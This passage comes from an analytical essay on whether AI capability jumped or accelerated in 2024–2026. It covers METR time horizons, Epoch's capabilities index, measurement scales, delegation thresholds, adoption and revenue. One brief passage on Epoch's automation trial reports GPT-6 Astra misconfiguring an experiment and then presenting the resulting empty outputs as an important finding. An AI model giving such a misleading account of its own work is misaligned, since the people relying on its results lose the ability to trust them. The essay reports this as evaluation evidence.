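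Todd thought the most plausible explanations for the leap at Anthropic were chance, including the effect of catching up, and an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. A company can bring progress forward by training a much larger model, but it cannot do this every two months. Todd also extrapolated a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos, which METR's tasks could not test at the time. That estimate now looks high, because more than half a year later METR measured GPT-6 Astra at about a working week on longer tasks. However, the new tasks may be harder.

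### Jump or change of pace

The evidence for a jump is strongest in 2024 and weak after that. Epoch's best-fitting description includes a one-time rise with the first reasoning models, though smooth curves fit almost as well. The time horizon data for November 2025 can be explained without a jump. Mythos was probably a jump of several months' progress for Anthropic, but not for the field. None of these is close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

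Anthropic's scores make it hard to separate a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph of those scores in several ways. dprkay agreed with METR's argument against a jump alone as the explanation, but found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data well. On that reading, the lasting acceleration is real but noticeably smaller than 1.9-fold. It is difficult to choose between this explanation and a 1.9-fold acceleration because the graph has so few models and dprkay had to guess which unnamed one was a Mythos model.

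The evidence for a change of pace in 2024 is much stronger. The change appears in three of Epoch's four measures and in METR's doubling times, which are more reliable than the estimate for any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the doubling times with the uncertainty in human completion times included. They changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons themselves changed much more. The time horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which would make the recent doublings more impressive than the early ones.

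It is still unclear whether the pace changed again in late 2025. It probably did at Anthropic. METR's estimate of 1.4 also suggests a change for all developers together, but the 3.6-month doubling time, the ECI score of Fable 5.2 and DeepMind's index show little sign of one. Nearly all of this evidence concerns work that a computer can mark.

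## Whether the scales can tell a jump from steady progress

A trend line can bend upwards because models improved faster, or because equal distances on its vertical axis represent unequal gains. In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, a contractor with the research group Forethought, argued that AI capability has no scale with equal steps. If he is right, "a big leap", "a small increment" and "steady progress" have no definite meaning until someone specifies a scale, so his argument favours neither side in the dispute about late 2025.

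### Order, equal steps and a true zero

An *ordinal scale* gives only an order, like finishing places in a race, where second place may be a second or an hour behind first. An *interval scale* also has equal steps, so a rise from 100°C to 120°C is twice as large as one from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is just the freezing point of water. A *ratio scale* also has a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 200 K is twice as hot as 100 K.

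An ordinal scale is enough to say that one model is better than another. People need a scale with equal steps to say that one release was a bigger leap than another, or that progress sped up. Claims that a model is "twice as capable" or "exponentially more capable" also require a true zero.

Exam marks are a ratio scale for counting right answers, since six is 50% more than four. But a student with six marks is not 50% better at mathematics than one with four. The marks probably rank the students correctly, but we can infer little else about their ability from them. Lewis compares this with football. Running speed is also measured on a ratio scale, and faster players are somewhat better on average, but running twice as fast doesn't make a player twice as good.

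Even a scale with a true zero can measure something other than what people care about. In chess, a player's strength can be defined so that doubling it doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. The best programs now never lose to people, which would make them infinitely stronger by that definition, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. They win partly by finding better moves and partly by never blundering.

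### How a formula sets the size of an ECI point

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It warns that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. But it treats a change in the index's slope as a sign of faster or slower progress, which Lewis disputes.

Epoch AI relates scores to ability by fitting the same type of S-shaped logistic curve to every benchmark. Each benchmark has its own slope and its own difficulty, which is the ability at which a model should score 50%. Epoch's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty.

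| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same ten-point rise in the index adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so the models would seem to improve much more to someone who followed only ARC-AGI than to someone who followed only WeirdML.

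The index corrects for such differences, but the correction depends on the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of ability, and a rise from 50% to 98% counts as four. These distances come from the choice of curve, and nobody measured them. If Epoch used another S-shaped curve, the cumulative bell curve, and still counted the rise from 50% to 73% as one unit, the larger rise would count as about 3.4.

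Lewis considers this choice fairly harmless, because any reasonable curve would show much the same broad trend. He worries more about the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks might each relate to general ability differently. Without that assumption, the scores determine the order of the models but put almost no limits on the distances between them.

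### One version step against everything before it

The time horizon looks like a better scale, because minutes have a true zero and equal steps. In METR's corrected estimates, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. That gain of 426 minutes is more than the distance from zero to Opus 4.5, so if minutes measured capability, an update that took less than three months would be a bigger advance than all earlier work on AI combined.

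In doublings, the comparison looks completely different:

*Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6: log₂(719 ÷ 293) ≈ 1.3 doublings*

*GPT-2 to Opus 4.5: log₂(17,580 seconds ÷ 2 seconds) ≈ 13 doublings*

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the two-second figure for GPT-2, a 2019 model, comes from METR's older set of tasks, so the 13 is approximate. On this scale, the step to Opus 4.6 was about a tenth of the progress since GPT-2.

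Most people would find the second description more sensible, and Lewis supports it by suggesting that the time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. An adult can recall an answer from the multiplication table much faster than a child who has not memorised it can work it out. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question that a doctoral student in mathematics can answer in an exam. Studies of how long people take over test questions find a similar pattern. If human working time does grow this way, a model whose ability rises steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon, and the explosive curve will reflect the way human working time varies as much as it reflects AI.

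METR's own data are consistent with this. Lewis found that a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional six percentage points in its overall score on METR's tasks. The ECI behaves similarly. When Epoch AI launched the index, it noted that five points roughly matched one doubling. Epoch AI puts the leading reasoning models' progress at 14 points a year, which would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months, almost exactly METR's 131 days. The two graphs show nearly the same trend, but progress looks steady on the ECI graph and explosive on METR's because their vertical axes differ.

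Employers pay for work by the hour, which could be a reason to measure AI progress in time, but doubling the horizon has not doubled output. In METR's trials, programmers went from being about a fifth slower with AI to perhaps a fifth faster, while the leading horizon grew roughly fivefold.

### Whether the tests caused the 2024 acceleration

Changing the scale, for example by taking logarithms, can turn a gradual acceleration into steady progress. But a sharp bend disappears only if the new scale has its own bend in the same place. Lewis suggests that METR's tasks and the ECI may both have such a bend, and that some of the acceleration in 2024 could be an artefact of it.

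For the ECI, he points out that many new benchmarks appeared at about the same time as reasoning models. Most of them tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are particularly good at. By his calculation, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, or about twice as steep without a statistical adjustment that pulls the slopes together. An index built increasingly from such tests would overstate the new models' general progress.

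METR's scale combines sets of tasks that cover different lengths. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) counts 66 very short tasks, each a single step of software work, 157 longer ones and five research projects. Small gains in accuracy per step matter more on long tasks, so steady improvement would look like acceleration once models had mastered the short tasks and begun to succeed at the long ones. Lewis finds that overall scores do start rising faster once they reach about 25%, close to where the short tasks end.

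An odd result from METR is consistent with this explanation. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR counted all those failures as successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR fits a single curve to all the tasks, and failures on easy ones make the curve shallower, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and closer to the decline on long tasks. Lewis takes this as a sign that short and long tasks need different curves. But occasional careless mistakes would produce the same result, so it doesn't specifically support his explanation.

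WeirdML is the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. It has a shallow slope, and its tests stayed the same when reasoning models arrived. Lewis would expect that result, but WeirdML is a single benchmark with a short record from before those models.

The evidence against the artefact is also incomplete. Steeper slopes alone would not bend the ECI trend, because the ECI formula estimates and allows for each benchmark's slope. The benchmarks would also have to depart systematically from the assumed curve, and nobody has shown that they do. In its original time-horizon study, METR recalculated the trend from 2023 to 2025 without the short tasks. The result was steeper, as Lewis notes, but METR judged that it was consistent with the trend since 2019.

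If the scale itself bends, any model that reaches that level should show the bend, but if new training caused it, only models with that training should. Epoch's separate trend lines rise 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest, which favours new training. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model without reasoning training, scored 130 in June 2024, and the first reasoning models that autumn already scored about 137 to 143. The line for models without reasoning training therefore includes few in the range where the two explanations predict different results.

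A reader suggested recalculating the ECI with other curves, or with only benchmarks older than the models they test. Lewis replied that he expected the acceleration to still appear, perhaps slightly weaker. Some real change of pace in 2024 remains the better explanation, since reasoning models also brought a new training method. But Lewis's argument is a good reason to doubt the change's exact size, and to stop treating the ECI and the time horizon as independent confirmations of it.

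### Unequal steps within the time horizon

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line between human time and AI difficulty with a flexible curve that could rise at different rates but never fall.

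Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so the curve was nearly flat in that range and close to straight elsewhere. A rise from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

To check that they had not merely fitted noise, they repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the groups of related tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results they had set aside. The curve's average errors were smaller than those of a METR-style formula on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, but the two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

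Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. When they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's, and closer to them than their own improved time horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of ability on these tasks than of the length of task a system can handle. So the acceleration on the chart does not depend on converting ability into human time. But Nguyen and Fithian assumed that every task separates strong and weak systems equally sharply, which Lewis doubts, so their analysis cannot settle his question about 2024.

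They also see no reason why the nearly straight relationship should continue beyond 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in their data. That matters for the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026. A modest improvement could raise horizons sharply if the relationship flattens again in the new range, and a large improvement could look small if it steepens.

### Errors in the human times

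The scale also depends on how accurately METR knows how long each task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the task times are experts' estimates, because METR had no usable human timings for those tasks. The share of estimates is much higher for long tasks. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

ErnestScribbler's November 2026 robustness check allowed for this uncertainty. It changed doubling times by less than 10% but affected the horizons more. The horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because the average of successful attempts leaves out people who would have needed longer. If the human times were all wrong by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

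An error that multiplies every task time by the same factor does not change the doubling time. If the true horizons were 2.3 times as long, Opus 4.5 would have 674 minutes and Opus 4.6 would have 1,654, but the step between them would still be 1.3 doublings. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the trend. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, typical experts would need longer for those tasks than METR recorded, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows.

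METR's analysis of its modelling assumptions describes an error in the opposite direction. It estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates are within a factor of four. With measurements that noisy, METR probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

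The choice of tasks matters even more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Without them, most models' 50% horizons change by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference comes from a handful of research projects that it did exceptionally well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

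A steady doubling time also doesn't establish how the trend will continue. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four growth curves that matched METR's data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

The doubling time also depends heavily on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed, whereas METR uses a fixed 50% success rate. For the same models and tasks over the same period, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months under the paper's definition and every 6.8 months under METR's.

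### The Bayesian ECI

Epoch AI has also revised its index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The method draws thousands of plausible sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes that fit the benchmark results, instead of looking for one best set. A model's ECI is its average across the draws, and Epoch reports a 90% interval alongside it. To compare two models, one can count the draws in which each comes out ahead.

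Epoch's intervals are useful when scores are close. One of its tables gives OpenAI's o3 an index of 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.6 (interval 142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so the order of the two models is uncertain.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because Epoch fixes them at 130 and 150 in every draw. The other models' intervals describe their positions relative to those two. These intervals assume the logistic curve is correct for every benchmark, so they don't account for Lewis's doubt about it. A narrow interval means the data determine a model's position on Epoch's scale precisely, but the steps on that scale could still be unequal.

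The choice of a logistic curve also affects how the new index handles perfect scores. A score of 100% would imply infinite ability, so Epoch AI changes it to 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that the results depend on this cutoff. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, 99% corresponds to an ability 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% to 33 points above it. A model's other scores and the allowance for noise reduce the cutoff's effect on the index.

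*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) is an independent version that uses four separate abilities instead of one. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution, which placed human experts slightly differently on the scale and moved the dates when AI would match the experts by between a few months and several years.

### What a change of scale leaves intact

The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was the best candidate for a jump in METR's data. It came about three months ahead of trend, assuming the time horizon doubles at a steady rate. The horizon had risen by 106 minutes in the roughly three and a half months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. If it had kept gaining minutes at that rate, the 426-minute rise to Opus 4.6 would have taken more than a year.

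| How one measures the step | Size | Position against trend |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 426 minutes | About a year ahead |
| Doublings | 1.3 doublings | About three months ahead |
| Doublings, private tasks only | About 0.6 of a doubling | Roughly on trend |

The last row assumes that Opus 4.5's horizon stays about the same without the public tasks. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years, which seems to avoid the problem of units, but the number of years still depends on the scale on which the trend is assumed to be straight.

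How far ahead a current model appears also depends on the trend line it is compared with. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2's record ECI score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The score is a record whichever line is used, but the model is more than five months ahead of a line extended from GPT-5 at Epoch's 14 points a year, and one month ahead of the steeper line through Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

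Rankings stay the same under any change of scale that keeps scores in order, and the choice of formula affects them fairly little. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with one that declines differently as problems get longer, using mathematical programming problems, and the two curves gave very similar rankings of the models. Rankings can still change with the choice of tests, since a model that leads in programming may be behind in something else.

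Changing the scale also does not change the dates of first successes. In November 2026, for example, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Lead times, such as how many months one company needs to match another's best score, do not change either, because they depend only on the order of the scores and the calendar.

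The size of a leap in capability depends on the scale used to measure it, and so does whether capability is gradually accelerating or growing exponentially. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons on METR's tasks have grown exponentially. But time horizons are measured in minutes of human work, so their growth shows that capability is growing exponentially only if someone can justify treating the two as proportional.

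Lewis still accepts some comparisons of size. People have no exact scale of democracy, yet they can say that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, and that the gap between the United States and North Korea is much larger. In the same way, the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-5 is plainly larger than the distance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Such judgements become unreliable when the gaps are similar, as with two consecutive releases a few months apart. For example, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 brought similar gains in time horizon, whether measured in minutes or in doublings, but they could still be far apart on a scale of usefulness if many practical jobs became possible between their two horizons.

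## How steady gains can change working practice abruptly

Two releases can extend the time horizon by the same amount but affect people's work very differently, because people usually either give a task to an agent or do it themselves. Even when success rates rise steadily, a small improvement can reverse that choice. This threshold effect is the simplest way to reconcile smooth capability trends with the abrupt change that programmers described.

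### When delegation starts to pay

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. An agent attempts it while the person does something else, and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent has failed, the person does the whole task by hand. With a probability of success *p*, delegation costs on average

*minutes = 20 + 60 × (1 − p)*

This is less than 60 once *p* exceeds one third. Delegation takes 62 minutes at 30% success and 56 at 40%. Someone who always picks the quicker method would therefore delegate none of these tasks to the 30% agent and all of them to the 40% agent, even though the better agent saves only four minutes per task over doing the work themselves. A reversal like Karpathy's, from having agents write a fifth of his code to four-fifths, therefore doesn't require a similarly large improvement in the model.

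In general, the success rate at which delegation starts to pay is the checking time divided by the time by hand.

| Time by hand | Time to check | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 33% |
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 8% |
| 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 75% |
| 4 hours | 20 minutes | 8% |
| 15 minutes | 20 minutes | Never pays |

Programmers can often check code by running automatic tests, whereas a lawyer checking a legal opinion may have to repeat much of the research. The required success rate also depends on price. If the agent's charges equal ten minutes of the person's pay, the agent needs a 50% success rate on the first task in the table. Elliot Stewart reports in *The Epoch Brief* (8 October 2026) that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. After a year of that decline, the charges would equal less than a minute's pay, and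 a 35% success rate would be enough.

The formula assumes that the check catches every failure. If it misses one in ten, and each missed failure takes up 300 minutes later, delegation saves time only when the agent's success rate is above 52%. The formula also assumes that people know how often the agent succeeds and how much time it saves them, which METR's first trial gives reason to doubt.

The change looks more abrupt when a person's tasks require similar success rates. If the required rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a ten-point improvement in AI's success rate changes the choice of whether to use it for a tenth of the tasks. If the required rates all fall between 30% and 40%, the same improvement can change that choice for every task.

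### Ord's constant failure rate

A longer task makes delegation pay at a lower success rate, but it also gives the agent more chances to fail. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant risk of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need:

*chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ half-life)*

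The half-life is the same as METR's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord's explanation is that a task has many steps, a mistake at any step can end the attempt, and agents are bad at recovering.

On this model, an agent has a 30% chance of completing the 60-minute task when its half-life is about 35 minutes, and a 40% chance when it is about 45 minutes. At METR's 131-day doubling time, that improvement takes about seven weeks.

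A fixed checking time makes the change even more abrupt. If checking takes 20 minutes however long the task is, an agent with a half-life of 37 minutes isn't worth using for anything, because short tasks take too long to check and it fails too many of the long ones. With a half-life of 40 minutes, delegating saves time on tasks of 40 to 80 minutes. With a half-life of 60 minutes, it saves time on tasks from just under half an hour to more than three hours. The half-life would grow from 37 to 60 minutes in about three months.

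If checking instead always takes a third as long as the task, delegation saves time on average for every task up to about 1.6 times the half-life, and this limit rises gradually. A sharp switch is therefore most likely when delegation also takes a fixed amount of time, for example to set up the agent or explain the job.

Many jobs also require far more than one success in three. In Ord's model, the longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third as long as the one it completes half the time, and the longest it completes 99% of the time is about a seventieth as long. With horizons doubling every seven months, as METR then estimated, agents would go from 50% to 80% success on a given task in about a year, and from 50% to 99% in about four years. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, those periods shrink to about six months and just under two years.

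### Tests of the constant rate

The results in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), already fit Ord's model imperfectly. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while the model predicts about three times. But both horizons doubled at almost the same rate, as it predicts.

Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve:

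*chance of success = 0.5^((task length ÷ half-life)^k)*

The new curve is the same as the original model when *k* is 1, but when *k* is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a one-hour half-life, a *k* of 0.6 reduces the longest task it completes 99% of the time (its 99% horizon) from 52 seconds to about 3. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the new curve, so Ord considers such horizons deeply uncertain.

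The failure rate may only appear to fall. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent completes about 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate fitted to the one-hour result would predict 20% for the two-hour tasks, so the risk seems to fall over time even though it is constant within each task.

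*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proved that METR-style curves generally cannot distinguish these explanations, and that many are also compatible with a failure rate that rises during a task. Data simulated with a constant failure rate within each task, but with tasks of varying difficulty, gave an apparent *k* of 0.53. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish the explanations, because an agent will tend to fail every time on tasks that are too hard for it.

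Zhao also tested whether a long task is just several short ones in a row. In four experiments with two reasoning models, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate even on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long tasks. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make production decisions, also found that the failure rate rises with task length, and recommends planning for less success than a constant failure rate predicts.

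These disagreements matter most for jobs that need very high reliability. In the 60-minute example, the choice depends only on the agent's success rate on that task, not on its success rates on longer ones.

### A much flatter curve for written work

Outside software, success may hardly depend on task length. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from American occupations. People with experience of the work rated the answers more than 60,000 times. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

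In Mertens and colleagues' data, models succeeded 60% of the time on average, and a task ten times as long lowered that by only about 6.6 percentage points. Ord's constant failure rate would lower it to under 1%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. In the Mertens data, those odds rise by about 8% per doubling, so a time horizon would mean little for this kind of work.

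Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI progress resembles a rising tide, which lifts success on short and long tasks together, rather than a wave that suddenly makes one group of tasks possible. Success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, going from 30% to 40% takes about a year.

This is strong evidence against sudden jumps in ability across office work. It doesn't rule out sudden changes in practice, since steady gains can bring many tasks past the same threshold at about the same time. The study also judged written answers, and its data stop just before the coding agents of November 2025.

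### Change that arrives late

Ord's original model implies that some hour-long tasks were worth delegating in early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes. But AI slowed down the programmers in METR's study that year, and Karpathy found agents unhelpful for nanochat in October. Their work was probably harder for an agent than METR's test tasks, and harder to check. People may also have been slow to make use of the models' abilities.

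An overhang exists when models are already good enough for a job but tools, habits and organisations have not caught up. When they do, working practice changes late and all at once. The time needed to learn a new tool can cause this even if everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose it takes 20 hours to learn to work with agents. In the 60-minute example, an agent with 40% success saves four minutes a task, so it takes 300 tasks to recover those 20 hours. At 70% success, it saves 22 minutes a task, so it takes about 55.

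Someone who does ten such tasks a week would need about seven months to recover the time spent learning the first agent, but less than six weeks for the second. If they insist on recovering that time within two months, they will ignore the first agent and adopt the second, which immediately cuts the time they spend on these tasks by more than a third. Free time over Christmas would make it easier to learn to use an agent, and so would better software around the model.

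Organisations face the same problem on a larger scale. The newsletter One Useful Thing points out that a company that wrote its AI plan before the winter of 2025 planned for a system that could do a couple of hours' work, with many errors. Within months, a single prompt could produce sixteen hours' work or more. People therefore experience "a steady doubling of capability as a series of shocks". The shock is only partly due to an overhang, because the models also improved during those months.

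Adoption inside OpenAI fits an overhang better than separate thresholds for each occupation. One Useful Thing reports that legal, HR and other non-technical staff there adopted agents at nearly the same rate as the coders. If each occupation had to wait until agents were good enough at its own work, lawyers should have lagged, because legal work is harder to check automatically than code. Having the same tool and seeing colleagues use it would explain the similar rates, although OpenAI's staff have unusually good reasons to try its products.

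Giving an older model the newest tools could separate the two mechanisms. If the older model then did nearly as well as the new one, most of the change would have come from the overhang.

### Use, spending and revenue

The broadest records are surveys, particularly Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the survey of 23,717 employees described in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, and SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and dev.ua's *OpenAI revealed how much its researchers spend on programming AI agents* give figures for OpenAI's researchers. Todd calculated revenue growth rates.

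| Record | Figures | Sharp bend? |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who ever use ChatGPT | 18% in 2023, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025, 44% in February 2026 | No |
| US employees who use AI | 21% in mid-2023, 50% in February 2026 | Too few figures to tell |
| Americans who use a chatbot weekly | 52% in February 2026, 65% in May | Fast growth, but too few figures to tell |
| Agent use per OpenAI researcher per day, at customer prices | $162 in July 2026, over $600 by mid-August | Yes, in mid-2026 |
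| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at 8-fold a year in early 2026 | No, a gradual one |
| Anthropic's revenue | Usually grew about 10-fold a year, but at 81-fold a year in early 2026 | Yes, in early 2026 |

The surveys show no break in late 2025. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), published on 19 December, found adoption roughly on trend. Pew's last two annual increases were 11 and 10 points, although Pew changed the question's wording in 2026. Stewart reported in October that near-daily AI use had more than doubled, but that growth could have been steady or sudden. The series is hard to extend because Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) changed both the period covered and the scale for days of use.

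A national average can rise smoothly even when individuals change their habits suddenly. If a million people each switch to agents in a single day, but on different days, the total rises gradually. These surveys also count people who occasionally ask a chatbot a question, so they are a poor measure of how many people delegate whole jobs.

Figures for the share of code that agents write would be more relevant, but the available ones are mostly snapshots or personal recollections. Karpathy's reversal came within about a month, while Ronacher's poll of 5,000 developers covered a single date. By autumn 2026, Narayanan was describing many teams that used AI to write almost all their code. These reports suggest a large change within about a year, but they cannot show that it happened in a particular month.

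The trend in OpenAI's spending on coding agents changed sharply. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted trend lines that could change slope and found the monthly doubling in the most recent period. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used agents only modestly. The agents' total running time stayed below the researchers' total working time until June. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked.

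Meanwhile, the agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose from January to July, at several levels of difficulty. A threshold effect would produce this combination of rising success and a sharp increase in use. The agents still needed considerable help. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Spending can also rise faster than useful work, because a researcher who trusts agents to run alone can start several at once instead of watching one. One Useful Thing reports that a quarter of OpenAI's staff run at least four at once every week. OpenAI also doesn't pay customer prices for its own models. The bend came more than half a year after November 2025, so it is evidence for a later change in practice.

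Anthropic's revenue matches the winter reports better. It roughly tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annual rate of 81-fold, just after coding agents had impressed so many programmers. Todd doubted that this growth could last, because there was not enough computing power to support it.

The growth rate of combined revenue can rise even if no single company's growth rate does. Suppose one company has sales of 9 that triple every year, and another has sales of 1 that grow tenfold every year. Their combined sales grow 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. Todd suggested that Anthropic's growing share of the market had a similar effect.

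Later figures are more mixed. In early October 2026, Stewart put annualised revenue (current sales projected over a year) at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. In December, Fortune cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's figure was about $50 billion and had barely changed in two months, though OpenAI said it was "rapidly growing". The two OpenAI estimates are hard to reconcile. Axios had also reported in October that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion counted sales through partners in full. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier, which is close to its usual growth rate.

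### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Use and spending show that people delegate more, but not whether the work is good enough. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a trial that judged AI by the standards Epoch applies to its own staff. The trial gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

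The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still made a graph too crowded to communicate its point.

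A piece of work can meet most requirements and still be unusable, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that delegation would succeed 65% of the time. But flawed work can save time. If a failure in the 60-minute example needs only 15 minutes of repair, delegation takes at most 35 minutes, even if the agent never gets everything right. Agents can therefore be useful well before they meet every requirement reliably, which they would have to do before people could leave a job to them.

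One task, making basic charts, did pass that point. Epoch removed it from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate this step. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including these two newer ones, met the employee standard. The two had record scores on the capabilities index but still did not complete the remaining work.

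Results on freelance projects are lower still. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of paid projects an agent completes to a professional standard. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% when the index began in late 2025, and that the figure was still below 5% by mid-2026.

### Predictions that could fail

People can use a threshold to explain almost any outcome after the fact. If programmers change their habits and freelancers don't, they can say that agents have passed the threshold for programming but not for freelance work. To avoid this, someone has to estimate the threshold before people switch. A company could time a sample of its tasks, measure how long checking the agent's work takes and record how often the agent succeeds, then write down the success rate at which it expects staff to start delegating.

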